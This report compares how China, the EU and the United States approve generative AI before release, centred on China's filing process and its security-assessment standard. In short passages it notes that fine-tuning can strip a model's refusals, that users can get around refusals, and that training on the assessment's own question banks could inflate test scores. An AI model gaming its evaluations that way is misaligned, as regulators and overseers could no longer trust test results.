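# Government approval of generative AI content before release: China, the EU, the United States and other countries compared

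## What counts as content approval before release?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request, and chatbots are its best-known form. Many countries let a company put a chatbot online and deal with any unlawful answers afterwards, much as they do with newspapers and websites. Some governments want to review chatbots before release. In China, a chatbot for the general public must be accepted by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The European Union asks developers for notices and documents, and the United States has invited them since June 2026 to submit their strongest models for voluntary testing.

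A content approval regime is a set of rules under which a public authority can stop or delay a release because of what the model might output. A government may test a model, put it on a list and require extensive documentation without having the power to stop or delay its release. It may also have that power under a rule whose name suggests only paperwork. Because names can mislead, it is more useful to ask who decides, what happens if the authority never answers, and whether the developer may release the product in the meantime.

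### Six instruments

The table runs roughly from the loosest instrument to the strictest. Individual laws depart from it in places.

| Instrument | Who decides on release? | Does silence mean consent? | May release go ahead meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The developer | No consent needed | Yes |
| Notification | The developer | No consent needed | Yes, unless the law adds a waiting period |
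| Self-assessment with documents | The developer, against legal requirements | No consent needed | Yes, once the developer's own assessment is complete |
| Registration | The developer; an office checks the papers | Rarely matters if the product is already out | Often yes |
| Third-party conformity assessment | An outside body with official accreditation | No | No |
| Licence | A public authority | Usually no, but some laws set a deadline | No |

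The United States uses voluntary testing. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, applies to "covered frontier models", whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the government. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models qualify. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release the model to other trusted partners. They can decline without breaking any rule, and the order bars using the scheme as authority for a mandatory licence. Google and Microsoft had agreed a month earlier to give access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Legally, this arrangement is at the bottom of the scale, though a company that also sells to the government may feel less free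 to decline.

Notification adds a duty to inform the authority. *Article 52* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, applies to developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many products. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting a threshold for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can reject that argument, and its decision determines how the model is classified and which duties apply. Article 52 does not give the Commission the power to block the launch.

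With self-assessment, the law sets requirements and the developer checks its own product against them. *Article 43* in the European Commission's edition of the same act, in its wording before the 2026 amendments, requires this "internal control" for most of the uses that the act lists as high-risk. The developer must finish the check before it sells the product, but it decides for itself whether the product passes, with no outside assessor. The duties for these listed uses start on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

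Registration puts the product on an official list. China, for example, keeps a register of recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what users see in a feed. Under the central government's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider whose service can sway public opinion or mobilise people must submit its details and a self-assessment report within 10 working days of starting the service. If the papers are complete, the authority has 30 working days to issue a registration number. The service is already running by then, so a slow review doesn't delay its release. This is arguably a lighter burden than a serious self-assessment before launch, but registration ranks higher on the scale because an office receives the file and can send it back.

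(China also uses "filing" and "registration" in narrower senses. Filing, *bei'an*, is the procedure for generative services that run their own or a fine-tuned model; registration, *dengji*, is a lighter local one for applications that call a model already on file. Both are in regular use: Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) counts 48 new services and 46 applications or functions in January and February 2026.)

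In third-party conformity assessment, an assessor other than the developer, which the EU calls a notified body, has to be satisfied. Article 43 of the EU AI Act requires one for biometric systems, such as face recognition, when the developer has not fully applied the official technical standards. Under Annex VII (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the body decides whether the developer's quality management meets the requirements and tells the developer. The assessor does not have to be a government office, but a public market regulator takes on the role for systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

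A licence is the strictest instrument. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing the most capable AI models, defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate safety. The proposal is modelled on the American agencies that regulate aircraft and medicines. Deadlines matter in such schemes because an understaffed regulator approves by default if the law lets a product through when time runs out. After a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people in the United States in 1937, a new law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject a new drug. Amendments in 1962 raised this to 180 days and required trials of whether the drug worked.

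The AI Act requires permission of this kind for tests, but not for release. A developer that wants to test a high-risk system on real people needs approval from the national market regulator. Under *Article 60*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the test counts as approved if the regulator does not answer within 30 days, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval.

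A government can also require a licence before a model is developed. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) distinguishes a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy one, and argues that a deployment licence may be inadequate for models capable of large-scale harm because someone could steal or leak a model before its launch. It would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes how a government could tighten its requirements in stages, first requiring companies to give notice of a large training run, later to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, and eventually to wait for approval.

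Each step up also requires more work from the state. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, assess the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing separately. A shorter version of their argument, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that a licensing regime needs a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing before sale, and that establishing these would take months if not years. Licensing might also burden small developers most and leave the market to a few rich ones.

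China's procedure for chatbots shows that an instrument's name is a poor guide to whether it requires approval. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a security assessment and a filing, and deal with "administrative permits" in a separate article, so on paper a filing is not a permit. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise reports that Angela Huyue Zhang describes the process as a registration, while Matt Sheehan describes something closer to a licence, because officials withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them. Chinese lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described officials testing models before launch and developers retraining them, sometimes over several rounds. The lawyers disagreed on many details, but on this evidence Sheehan's reading is the better one, because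 a service that cannot launch until the regulator is satisfied effectively needs a licence.

### What the authority reviews

Content review examines what a model says, while capability review examines what it enables people to do. The Interim Measures forbid, among other things, incitement to overturn the socialist system, ethnic hatred, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". An examiner can test for these by asking the chatbot questions and checking its answers against the list. The American order is about cyber capability, so an examiner has to find out whether someone could use the model to break into computers they otherwise couldn't, and they can't establish that by reading a few answers.

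Content approval and capability approval overlap, since working attack code is also text. A chatbot that reliably refuses to discuss a forbidden subject satisfies a content examiner, but the refusal is less reassuring to a capability examiner, because the model still has the ability and a user who gets around the refusal can use it. A regulator that withholds permission because a model is too good at hacking is therefore running a capability approval regime, which may use all the same procedures as content approval but needs different tests.

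Some rules also apply to models, while others apply to services. A model is the trained system itself, in practice a very large file of numbers. A service is the app or programming interface that a company builds on a model, with user accounts, standing instructions and filters. China regulates the service. The Interim Measures cover generation offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. Zou and Zhang (2025) write in *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* that the first draft covered more than public-facing services and that regulators narrowed it after consultation.

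According to Stanford's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), the EU's AI Act also sorted systems by their intended use until negotiators added duties for general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Even so, the act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions.

If approval applies to services, one model can require many procedures because it can be used in many services. Bit Wise notes that Baidu, the Chinese search company, made separate filings for its ERNIE model as a consumer product and as technology for business clients. A rule on services is also hard to apply to an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because there may be no operator to regulate. A rule on models applies when the model is published, but the regulator then has to judge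 it without knowing what people will build with it. A mistaken approval would also be hard to correct. Stanford's report concludes that companies and governments can do little to control the effects of an open-weight model once it is released.

### Prior restraint and later penalties

Prior restraint is the legal term for stopping speech before publication. England's Parliament ordered the licensing of printed works in 1643, and John Milton wrote *Areopagitica* against the order. English press licensing lapsed in 1695. The US Constitution forbids prior restraint by the government, with some exceptions. One reason for treating prior restraint more severely than punishment after publication is that a prosecutor has to identify a published statement and show which law it broke, whereas a licensor can block a work by not responding to the application.

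Prior review is milder than prior restraint because an official reads the material in advance but cannot forbid it. Voluntary testing in the United States is closer to prior review, while a Chinese filing that holds up a launch is closer to prior restraint.

The analogy with printing is imperfect, because the licensor of 1643 could read the finished pamphlet, while a chatbot has produced almost none of its eventual output before launch. The examiner sees its answers to a sample of questions and has to decide whether the way it generally answers is acceptable. Such approval cannot clear any particular sentence, which may be why governments that require it also impose penalties after release. The Chinese central government's Interim Measures hold the provider responsible as the producer of the content. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop generating it, correct the model by further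 training and report it. The draft had gone further and set a three-month limit for the retraining, as Zou and Zhang report. Regulators can suspend a service over serious violations and can have foreign services that break the rules blocked.

### Where a developer can restrict output

A developer can act in three places, whichever authority is involved. China's technical standard for the security assessment, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), divides its requirements in much the same way, among the training data, the model and the safety measures of the service.

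The earliest place to control content is the training data, where a developer can remove documents so that the model never learns from them. Users cannot easily undo this, but the method is clumsy. The developer must decide what to remove before training, the most expensive stage, and the model may still infer the removed information from harmless sources.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training, after the main one, in which the developer trains the model on examples of the behaviour it wants. If the examples show refusals of certain requests, the model learns to refuse similar ones, but it also tends to refuse some that only look similar. The model keeps most of its underlying knowledge, and anyone who has its parameters can remove the refusals with more fine-tuning.

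Finally, the developer can add filters, which are separate software that checks the user's request, the model's answer, or both. The crudest filter is a list of banned words, and Bit Wise describes a keyword blocking list as one of the documents in a Chinese filing. A company can change such a list in minutes without changing the model. But the filter is part of the service, so a person who downloads an open-weight model does not get it. An examiner who tests through an ordinary user account sees only that no answer came back, and often cannot tell which of the three layers was responsible.

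### One chatbot in three countries

Suppose that before a chatbot's public release, a regulator uses a test account to ask it questions on sensitive subjects, and keeps the service offline until the answers satisfy the regulator. This is a content approval regime, even if the statute refers only to filing.

In the second country, the company sends the regulator a description of the model and launches the next morning. This is notification, however long the form is. If the notice had to arrive 30 days before launch and the regulator could object to the chatbot's likely answers during that time, the country would have a content approval regime in which silence means consent. A power to shut the service down after launch would not create an approval regime, because the release would already have happened.

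In the third country, the company can launch without any approval, but a court may still order it to pay someone the chatbot defames. If the company fears that enough, it may train the model to avoid lawful statements about real people too, which lawyers call collateral censorship. Users there could then get nearly as many refusals as users in the first country. They could get exactly the same refusals if the company finds it cheaper to release one version everywhere and uses the one it tuned for the first country's examiners.

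## How does a service get permission to launch in China?

A company that wants to open its own chatbot to the Chinese public has to satisfy its provincial internet office and then the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing. The legal basis is Article 17 of the Interim Measures (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which seven government bodies led by the CAC issued in July 2023. It requires a provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and complete an algorithm filing. The article does not mention test accounts, official tests of the model or waiting for acceptance. Officials added those steps in practice, and companies learn about them from local guides and lawyers. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had started first and that formal law might follow later.

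### How regulators softened the draft

The CAC's first draft, from April 2023, required every provider to submit a security assessment to the national regulator before offering a product to the public. The final version limits this duty to services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and it omits the word "before" (the two versions are compared side by side in Cai, 2023, *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*). The omission had little practical effect, because officials still test public chatbots before launch.

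The more important changes relaxed the draft's requirements. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could have promised. Under the final text, developers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability. The draft would also have made them guarantee that their training data was truthful and objective, but they now have to take measures to make it more so. Regulators also dropped a requirement to collect users' real identities and removed the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, leaving fines to older laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

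The final text also added the exemption for research and internal use. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, says this greatly lightened the burden on developers at the research stage and reassured companies that wanted the technology only for their own work. The final text kept the ban on politically forbidden content, with small changes in wording.

### Which services need approval

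The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation comes from rules that the CAC issued in 2018, long before chatbots were popular. According to the foreword to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), the rules required such services to do more self-inspection when they went online or added functions. USITO's *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services* (2018) lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, chat groups, public accounts, short videos, live streams and mini-apps among the services covered. Most of these let one user reach many others, so a company could plausibly have argued that the phrase didn't cover a chatbot that answers one person in private.

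Officials read the filing duty broadly, however. *AI企业出海（二）*, another Han Kun guide (刘, 段 and colleagues, 2026), lists text, image, code, audio and video generation for the public as examples of services that must file. On that reading, it is hard to think of a public generative service that would be exempt. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials sometimes apply the duty to products meant only for business users.

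### From self-assessment to filing number

A company usually needs two filings, both called *bei'an*. The older is the algorithm filing, which began with recommendation algorithms. The Guangzhou Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes it as an online form in two parts, first for the company and then for the algorithm. The company attaches a letter of commitment, an account of how it meets its responsibility for algorithm safety, a self-assessment report and a description of the algorithm for publication. Bit Wise's lawyers called this largely a formality.

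The harder one is the filing for generative services, often called the large-model filing. In Guangzhou it works as follows:

1. The company gets the filing form from the provincial internet office.
2. It tests its own model and writes a security assessment report. It adds the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its staff used to label training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
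3. It submits the documents together with test accounts and details of its programming interface.
4. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company corrects the papers or adjusts the model in line with the office's feedback, and submits again.
5. The provincial office sends the file to the national CAC, which reviews the documents and the model a second time. A company that fails here has to start a new filing.
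6. A company that passes receives a filing number, which the CAC publishes.

The test accounts come in two versions, one with the service's moderation filters and one without. The examiner can ask the same question on both to find out how much of the good behaviour would remain if the filters failed.

In Bit Wise's 2024 interviews, some sources said that provincial offices tested models, while others said that they only forwarded documents. The Guangzhou guide and 刘, 段 and colleagues now both say that the province does the first review and the technical test, and that Beijing makes the final decision. It is less clear who runs the test. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced tests to third-party agencies, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies.

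A company may go through several rounds, and it doesn't always learn why. In *Communist AI?*, Davies cites a Financial Times interview with a company that was unsure why its model had failed the first round. The model passed after the company spent some time "guessing and adjusting". Guangzhou promises feedback in its guide, so practice may have improved since then, or it may differ between provinces.

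The best recent figure on duration comes from Beijing, where city officials said at a February 2026 press conference that filing now takes two months on average (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). They credited one-on-one guidance for the shorter time. Beijing had 216 filed models by then, the most of any place in the country. These officials also help run the procedure, and an average over finished filings would leave out companies that are still revising their models.

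Published figures on cost are scarcer, and much of the cost probably comes from changing the product. Sabio, in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, warns that the filing can affect a product's model architecture, hosting, data flows and moderation system, and even the choice of Chinese company to operate it. Sabio was writing for a consultancy that helps foreign companies enter China and so has an interest in making the filing sound difficult. But Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, also judge that Chinese AI companies carry perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, although regulators have spent three years streamlining the process. One recent simplification is a website that the Cyberspace Administration of China opened on 9 November 2026. According to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026), the website handles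 generative AI and algorithm filings in one place and replaces the separate algorithm system.

### Registration for apps that use a filed model

A company that registers an app doesn't need a security assessment report, though in Guangzhou it still submits documents and test accounts. It receives a launch number instead of a filing number.

Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* advises foreign companies that they will probably need only registration if their product directly uses a filed model. A foreign company that brings its own model, or fine-tunes one, must go through the full filing. This difference gives app makers a strong reason to choose a model the state has already tested. The CAC's review of a single model therefore also affects what the apps built on it can generate.

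Apps that are already online must display the name and number of the model they use in a prominent place or on the product page. Users and officials can then check an app against the public list.

### What the counts leave out

By 31 October 2026, China had 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Bit Wise had counted 190 filed models in August 2024. Most of the growth came after that, as MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert show.

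| Date | Filed | Registered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 190 | not given | Bit Wise |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | Cyberspace Administration of China |

The CAC accepted 449 filings from March to October 2026, slightly more than the 446 in all of 2025. Registrations nearly doubled over the same period. In September and October, local offices registered 224 applications and the CAC accepted 133 filings, so most newcomers now build on a model that someone else has filed.

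None of this shows how many companies fail, because the government publishes only successes. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company can hardly fail permanently, because it adjusts the model and tries again. The list omits companies that are still retuning their models, as well as those that gave up or never applied.

The Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models and that about 45% of them had completed the filing. The other 55% had not necessarily failed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the models and may never have intended to offer them to the public. If none of those 60 had filed, the share among the rest would be about 56%. Some of the other developers may not have applied either. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of applications and the number of rounds each one took.

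### What falls outside

A bank that uses a model only to help its staff write reports is exempt from the Interim Measures. A company that sells model access to other businesses is less clearly exempt, because Article 22's definition of a provider includes anyone who offers a generative service through a programming interface. The exemption for internal use is unlikely to cover the company if its customers build public apps on that interface.

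The Interim Measures do not mention open-weight models. On a plain reading, publishing a model for download is not providing a service that generates content, so the developer would not need to file, but anyone who then ran the model as a public chatbot in China would. The Measures don't settle the point, however, and authorities sometimes act against open-source material. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) reports that they removed nine open-source datasets.

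Launches abroad are also exempt, since the users are not in mainland China. Bit Wise suggested in 2024 that some companies might launch overseas first while waiting for a result in China, or focus on business customers.

Developers exempt from the filing may still need an ethics review. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes ethics rules, in force since March 2026, that require developers to submit three categories of research to outside experts. One category is models that can mobilise public opinion or influence social values. The rules apply to research and development, which the Interim Measures do not cover.

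A public service may also need an ordinary business permit. 刘, 段 and colleagues explain that a commercial internet service requires an internet content licence, and that foreign investors can generally own no more than half of a company that holds one. This limit affects how a foreign developer can enter the market, but it is unrelated to a chatbot's output.

### Changes after approval

Approval covers the service as the company described it, but developers often change their models. Article 17 requires a provider to update or cancel its filing when necessary, but it doesn't specify how much retraining turns an approved model into a new one. The 2018 rules are only slightly more precise, calling for another self-assessment when a service expands its functions.

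Adding a new kind of device can send a provider back to the regulator. A headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026) reports that Apple's AI service completed a filing on 9 November to add tablets and laptops. But formal changes appear to be rare, as the CAC's notice for September and October records a change to only one service's filing. More than a thousand services are on file, so there were surely many more model updates than that. Either most updates don't count as changes, or officials deal with them in the continuing contact that Bit Wise's sources described.

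### Companion services

The rules for companion chatbots, which imitate a person and keep up an emotional relationship with the user, are more specific about changes. The CAC published draft rules at the end of December 2025, after a debate in which Chinese policy experts often cited an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. The CAC and four other agencies then issued the final measures, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, and these took effect in July 2026.

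Deciding which chatbots to include was difficult. Singer and Sheehan noted that the draft's definition could cover almost every public chatbot, since nearly all of them imitate human conversation and respond to emotion when a user brings it up. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps to write China's technical standards, proposed that a dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises the user's emotions, those emotions affect its answers, and it replies in a structured empathetic style. Legal 500 reports that the final measures apply to continuous emotional interaction and exclude customer service and learning assistants that don't involve it.

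Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI. They may not encourage dependence, glorify self-harm or manipulate users into harmful decisions, and they may not offer virtual partners or virtual relatives to minors. When a user is in serious distress, the provider must offer support and, where necessary, reach an emergency contact. The draft had gone further and required a human to take over the conversation if a user clearly raised self-harm. Singer and Sheehan cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a seemingly private conversation could make matters worse.

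A provider must submit a new safety assessment report to the provincial internet office after a major technical change, or when its audience reaches a threshold such as one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Size is a reasonable trigger, because harmful behavior in a popular companion service affects more people. These reports come after launch, so they are required in addition to the filing. The CAC counted 133 services that completed a filing in September and October, one of which was a companion service.

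### Enforcement campaigns and app stores

Much of the enforcement comes in campaigns. In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month "Clear and Bright" campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase aimed to remove illegal applications and improve the identification of AI-generated content, and the second targeted impersonation, rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025). CGTN's *China tackles over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025) reports that officials had dealt with more than 3,500 products by June, including mini-programs and AI agents. In Shanghai, regulators listed unregistered AI services among their six targets, along with voice cloning and tools that digitally undress people. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that about 2,700 agents were taken down there.

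The filing duty became more prominent in 2026. On 30 April the CAC started a four-month campaign whose first phase targeted, among other things, failure to complete the large-model filing, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The CAC then opened a platform where the public can report violations, and by early July regulators had removed more than 14,000 illegal AI products and over six million posts. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026) links Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek with the first-phase results, so the campaign also involved well-known developers. According to a later tally in the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), authorities removed or penalised 5.6 million posts, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 apps.

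These totals combine services that lacked a filing with deepfake tools, mislabelled content and much else, so we can't use them to work out how many companies launched without permission. But the 14,000 products outnumber the roughly 2,200 entries on the official lists by more than six to one, though many of the products were probably small agents or websites. It seems that a developer can often put a small product online without seeking permission and hope that no one notices.

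Launching without the required permits is harder for an app that depends on an app store. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that in July 2023 a leading store removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, telling developers that the apps lacked the permits to operate in China. In November 2026 Apple added a page to its developer portal for generative AI filings and security assessment records. New apps distributed in mainland China must provide this information when they apply, and existing ones have until 31 January 2027, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). A developer that uses someone else's model may also have to submit the authorisation or usage agreement. The CAC thus benefits from a paperwork check before launch that the app store carries out.

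### Is it a licence?

Apple's wait for approval of its own AI service suggests that filing works more like a licence than a registration, since a company that only had to send in a form would have little reason to wait for an answer. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for the company's devices, received Chinese regulatory approval in July 2026 (Tate, 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*). Li (2026), in *Apple Intelligence edges closer to China with Alibaba Qwen integration*, calls this a key milestone after a prolonged delay. In October regulators cleared Alibaba's models for use in the service, which was still not available in mainland China nearly two years after its debut elsewhere (Tate, 2026, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*). Apple also had to arrange partnerships with Chinese companies, so the regulator may not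 have caused all of the delay.

Angela Huyue Zhang takes the opposing view, based on lawyers' observations that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and did not need a licence before launch. Three facts support her view. The Interim Measures do not describe the filing as a permit anywhere. The older algorithm filing is due only after a service starts, so it can't delay a launch. And the 955 registered applications went through local offices without a security assessment report, which is close to what those lawyers described.

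Matt Sheehan's description fits a company with its own model and a large public audience much better than Zhang's does. Officials can test the company's model, send it back and withhold the filing number that app stores ask for. Legal 500's 2026 guide tells providers to complete the filing before launch. Zhang's account is more accurate for an app built on a filed model, though that model's developer has already been through the stricter process. China therefore has a licence for models that serve the public and something like a registration for the apps that use them, but many small products have neither.

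Whether the process is called a filing or a permit still matters to a company that disagrees with the regulator. China's Administrative Licensing Law requires an agency that refuses a permit to give written reasons and explain how to appeal. As long as the filing is officially not a permit, a developer whose model keeps failing probably can't demand either. Chinese scholars haven't agreed on the legal nature even of the older algorithm filing. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, would classify it as an administrative fact, roughly an official act that does not itself change anyone's rights.

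## What must a model pass in China's security assessment?

To pass, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. On a third, broader set, at least 90% of its output must be acceptable. The developer also has to screen its training data and keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. These figures come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese word translated as "security" in the title, *anquan*, also means "safety", and most of the tests concern what a model may generate.

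### A recommended standard

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. Mandatory standards usually begin with plain "GB", as does the one for labelling AI-generated content, according to Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. A company therefore doesn't break the law merely by departing from GB/T 45654, but a developer that wants to launch has little reason to treat it as optional. China Briefing notes that regulators frequently use recommended standards as the benchmark for binding rules, including the Interim Measures, and the introduction to GB/T 45654 lists support for filing among its purposes. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) found that some local governments also pay companies for a successful filing, with Shenzhen offering up to one million yuan per registered algorithm.

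The standard's main text contains the 90% mark and a limit on bad training data. Two appendices are officially "for reference". The first lists 31 risks. The second gives the sizes of the keyword list and question banks, and the 95% and 5% marks for refusals. A developer can't really ignore the first appendix, because the main text defines acceptable output as containing none of the 31 risks.

All these thresholds are older than the standard. SAC/TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set them in February 2024 in a technical document called TC260-003. That document had the refusal marks in its main text and made the list of risks compulsory. In May 2024 the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024) made the list reference material and left all three marks out of the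 main text. The final version restored only the 90% mark to the main text, so the refusal test as written is now less strict than in TC260-003.

The 2025 text also drops TC260-003's requirement that a developer building on someone else's model choose one already on file, its ban on training on information that China blocks, the three managers' signatures needed for an in-house assessment, and a paragraph on long-term dangers. Under the old document, providers had to act against users who entered illegal or unhealthy content three times in a row or five times in a day, for example by suspending the service. Providers now choose the number themselves. A new part covers models that run on the user's own device, where a security module must check the output with tools such as a keyword list and update the list regularly when the device is online.

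SAC/TC260 lists 41 organisations as drafters of the 2025 standard. They include Baidu, the cloud divisions of Alibaba and Huawei, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. DeepSeek, which was not a drafter in 2024, is also listed. Developers thus helped to write a test that their own models must pass. They may have preferred pass marks they could reach, but the pass marks stayed the same when DeepSeek joined.

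### The 31 risks

The first appendix sorts the risks into five groups. The second sets a minimum number of keywords and test questions for each risk, with higher minimums for the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | General test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Inciting people to overthrow the socialist system; harming the national image; promoting terrorism; pornography | 200 | 50 |
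| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets; unfair competition | None set | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damaging someone's reputation; using their likeness; exposing private information | None set | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or useless answers in medicine, counselling or finance | None set | 20 |

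A content moderator in any country would recognize much of this list. The first group is more specific to China and also vague. For example, an examiner has to decide whether a critical answer about air pollution harms the national image. Each of the first four groups also ends with a catch-all entry, such as "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", so a developer can't be sure it has covered everything.

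### Screening the training data

Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source. It then repeats the check on the data it has collected. "Illegal or unhealthy" mainly means content with any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. A source can be a domain name, so a developer might have to leave out an entire news site because slightly more than one article in twenty is unacceptable.

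Next, the developer filters all the remaining data and checks the result. People examine a random sample of at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean. Software examines a sample of at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean. Developers may use foreign data if they combine it "reasonably" with Chinese data, but the standard doesn't give a ratio.

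### Keywords

The keyword list needs at least 10,000 entries, and the developer is supposed to update it at least once a week. The minimums for individual risks add up to only 2,500, so the developer decides what most of the list covers. The developer can use the keywords to clean training data, screen users' questions and check the model's answers.

China Media Project found signs of such lists in August 2025, after police beat protesters in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan. When it entered "Jiangyou police", chatbots from Zhipu and Moonshot immediately declined to answer. DeepSeek's chatbot began to write about the protests and then deleted everything, which suggests that a filter caught the text after the model produced it. People online had started writing "soy sauce" instead, which is also pronounced *jiangyou*. Moonshot's and Baidu's chatbots recognized the substitution and gave some information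 about the bullying case that had set off the protests. A company that updates its list weekly can block news more recent than the model's training, but only under the names its staff have thought of.

### The question banks

For the output tests, the developer needs three banks of questions, which it builds itself.

| Bank | Minimum size | Sample for the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General content | 2,000 | 1,000 for human judges and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in each sample |
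| Questions to refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions to answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The banks must cover every language and every type of content that the service supports, and the developer is supposed to update them monthly. The developer also writes the procedure for deciding whether an answer contains one of the 31 risks. The provincial and national offices then run their own tests. Euronews reports that officials' questions cover political topics and President Xi Jinping.

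Officials have apparently asked for much larger question banks than the standard requires. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. These numbers are at least ten times the written minimums. Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* also draws on the Wall Street Journal, but gives 2,000 questions and a 95% refusal rate, which matches the standard. The demands may vary over time or between offices.

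The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, before any filter has changed it, so a developer can't reach it with a keyword filter alone and has to train the model. The standard suggests building a bank of questions that produce risky output, tuning the model on them and testing it again. It doesn't require the developer to keep those questions out of the banks used for the assessment. If the same questions appear in both, a good score may mean only that the model has learned the answers to those questions.

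*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes the standard as covering a model's whole life, from data collection to monitoring after launch. The developer must repeat its own assessment after every important update, though neither the standard nor the Interim Measures defines "important".

### Why a model can't just refuse

A refusal normally contains none of the political, discriminatory or unlawful content on the list, so it counts as acceptable. A model that refused every question would probably pass the general test and would score 100% on the forbidden questions, so it would fail only on the bank of permitted questions.

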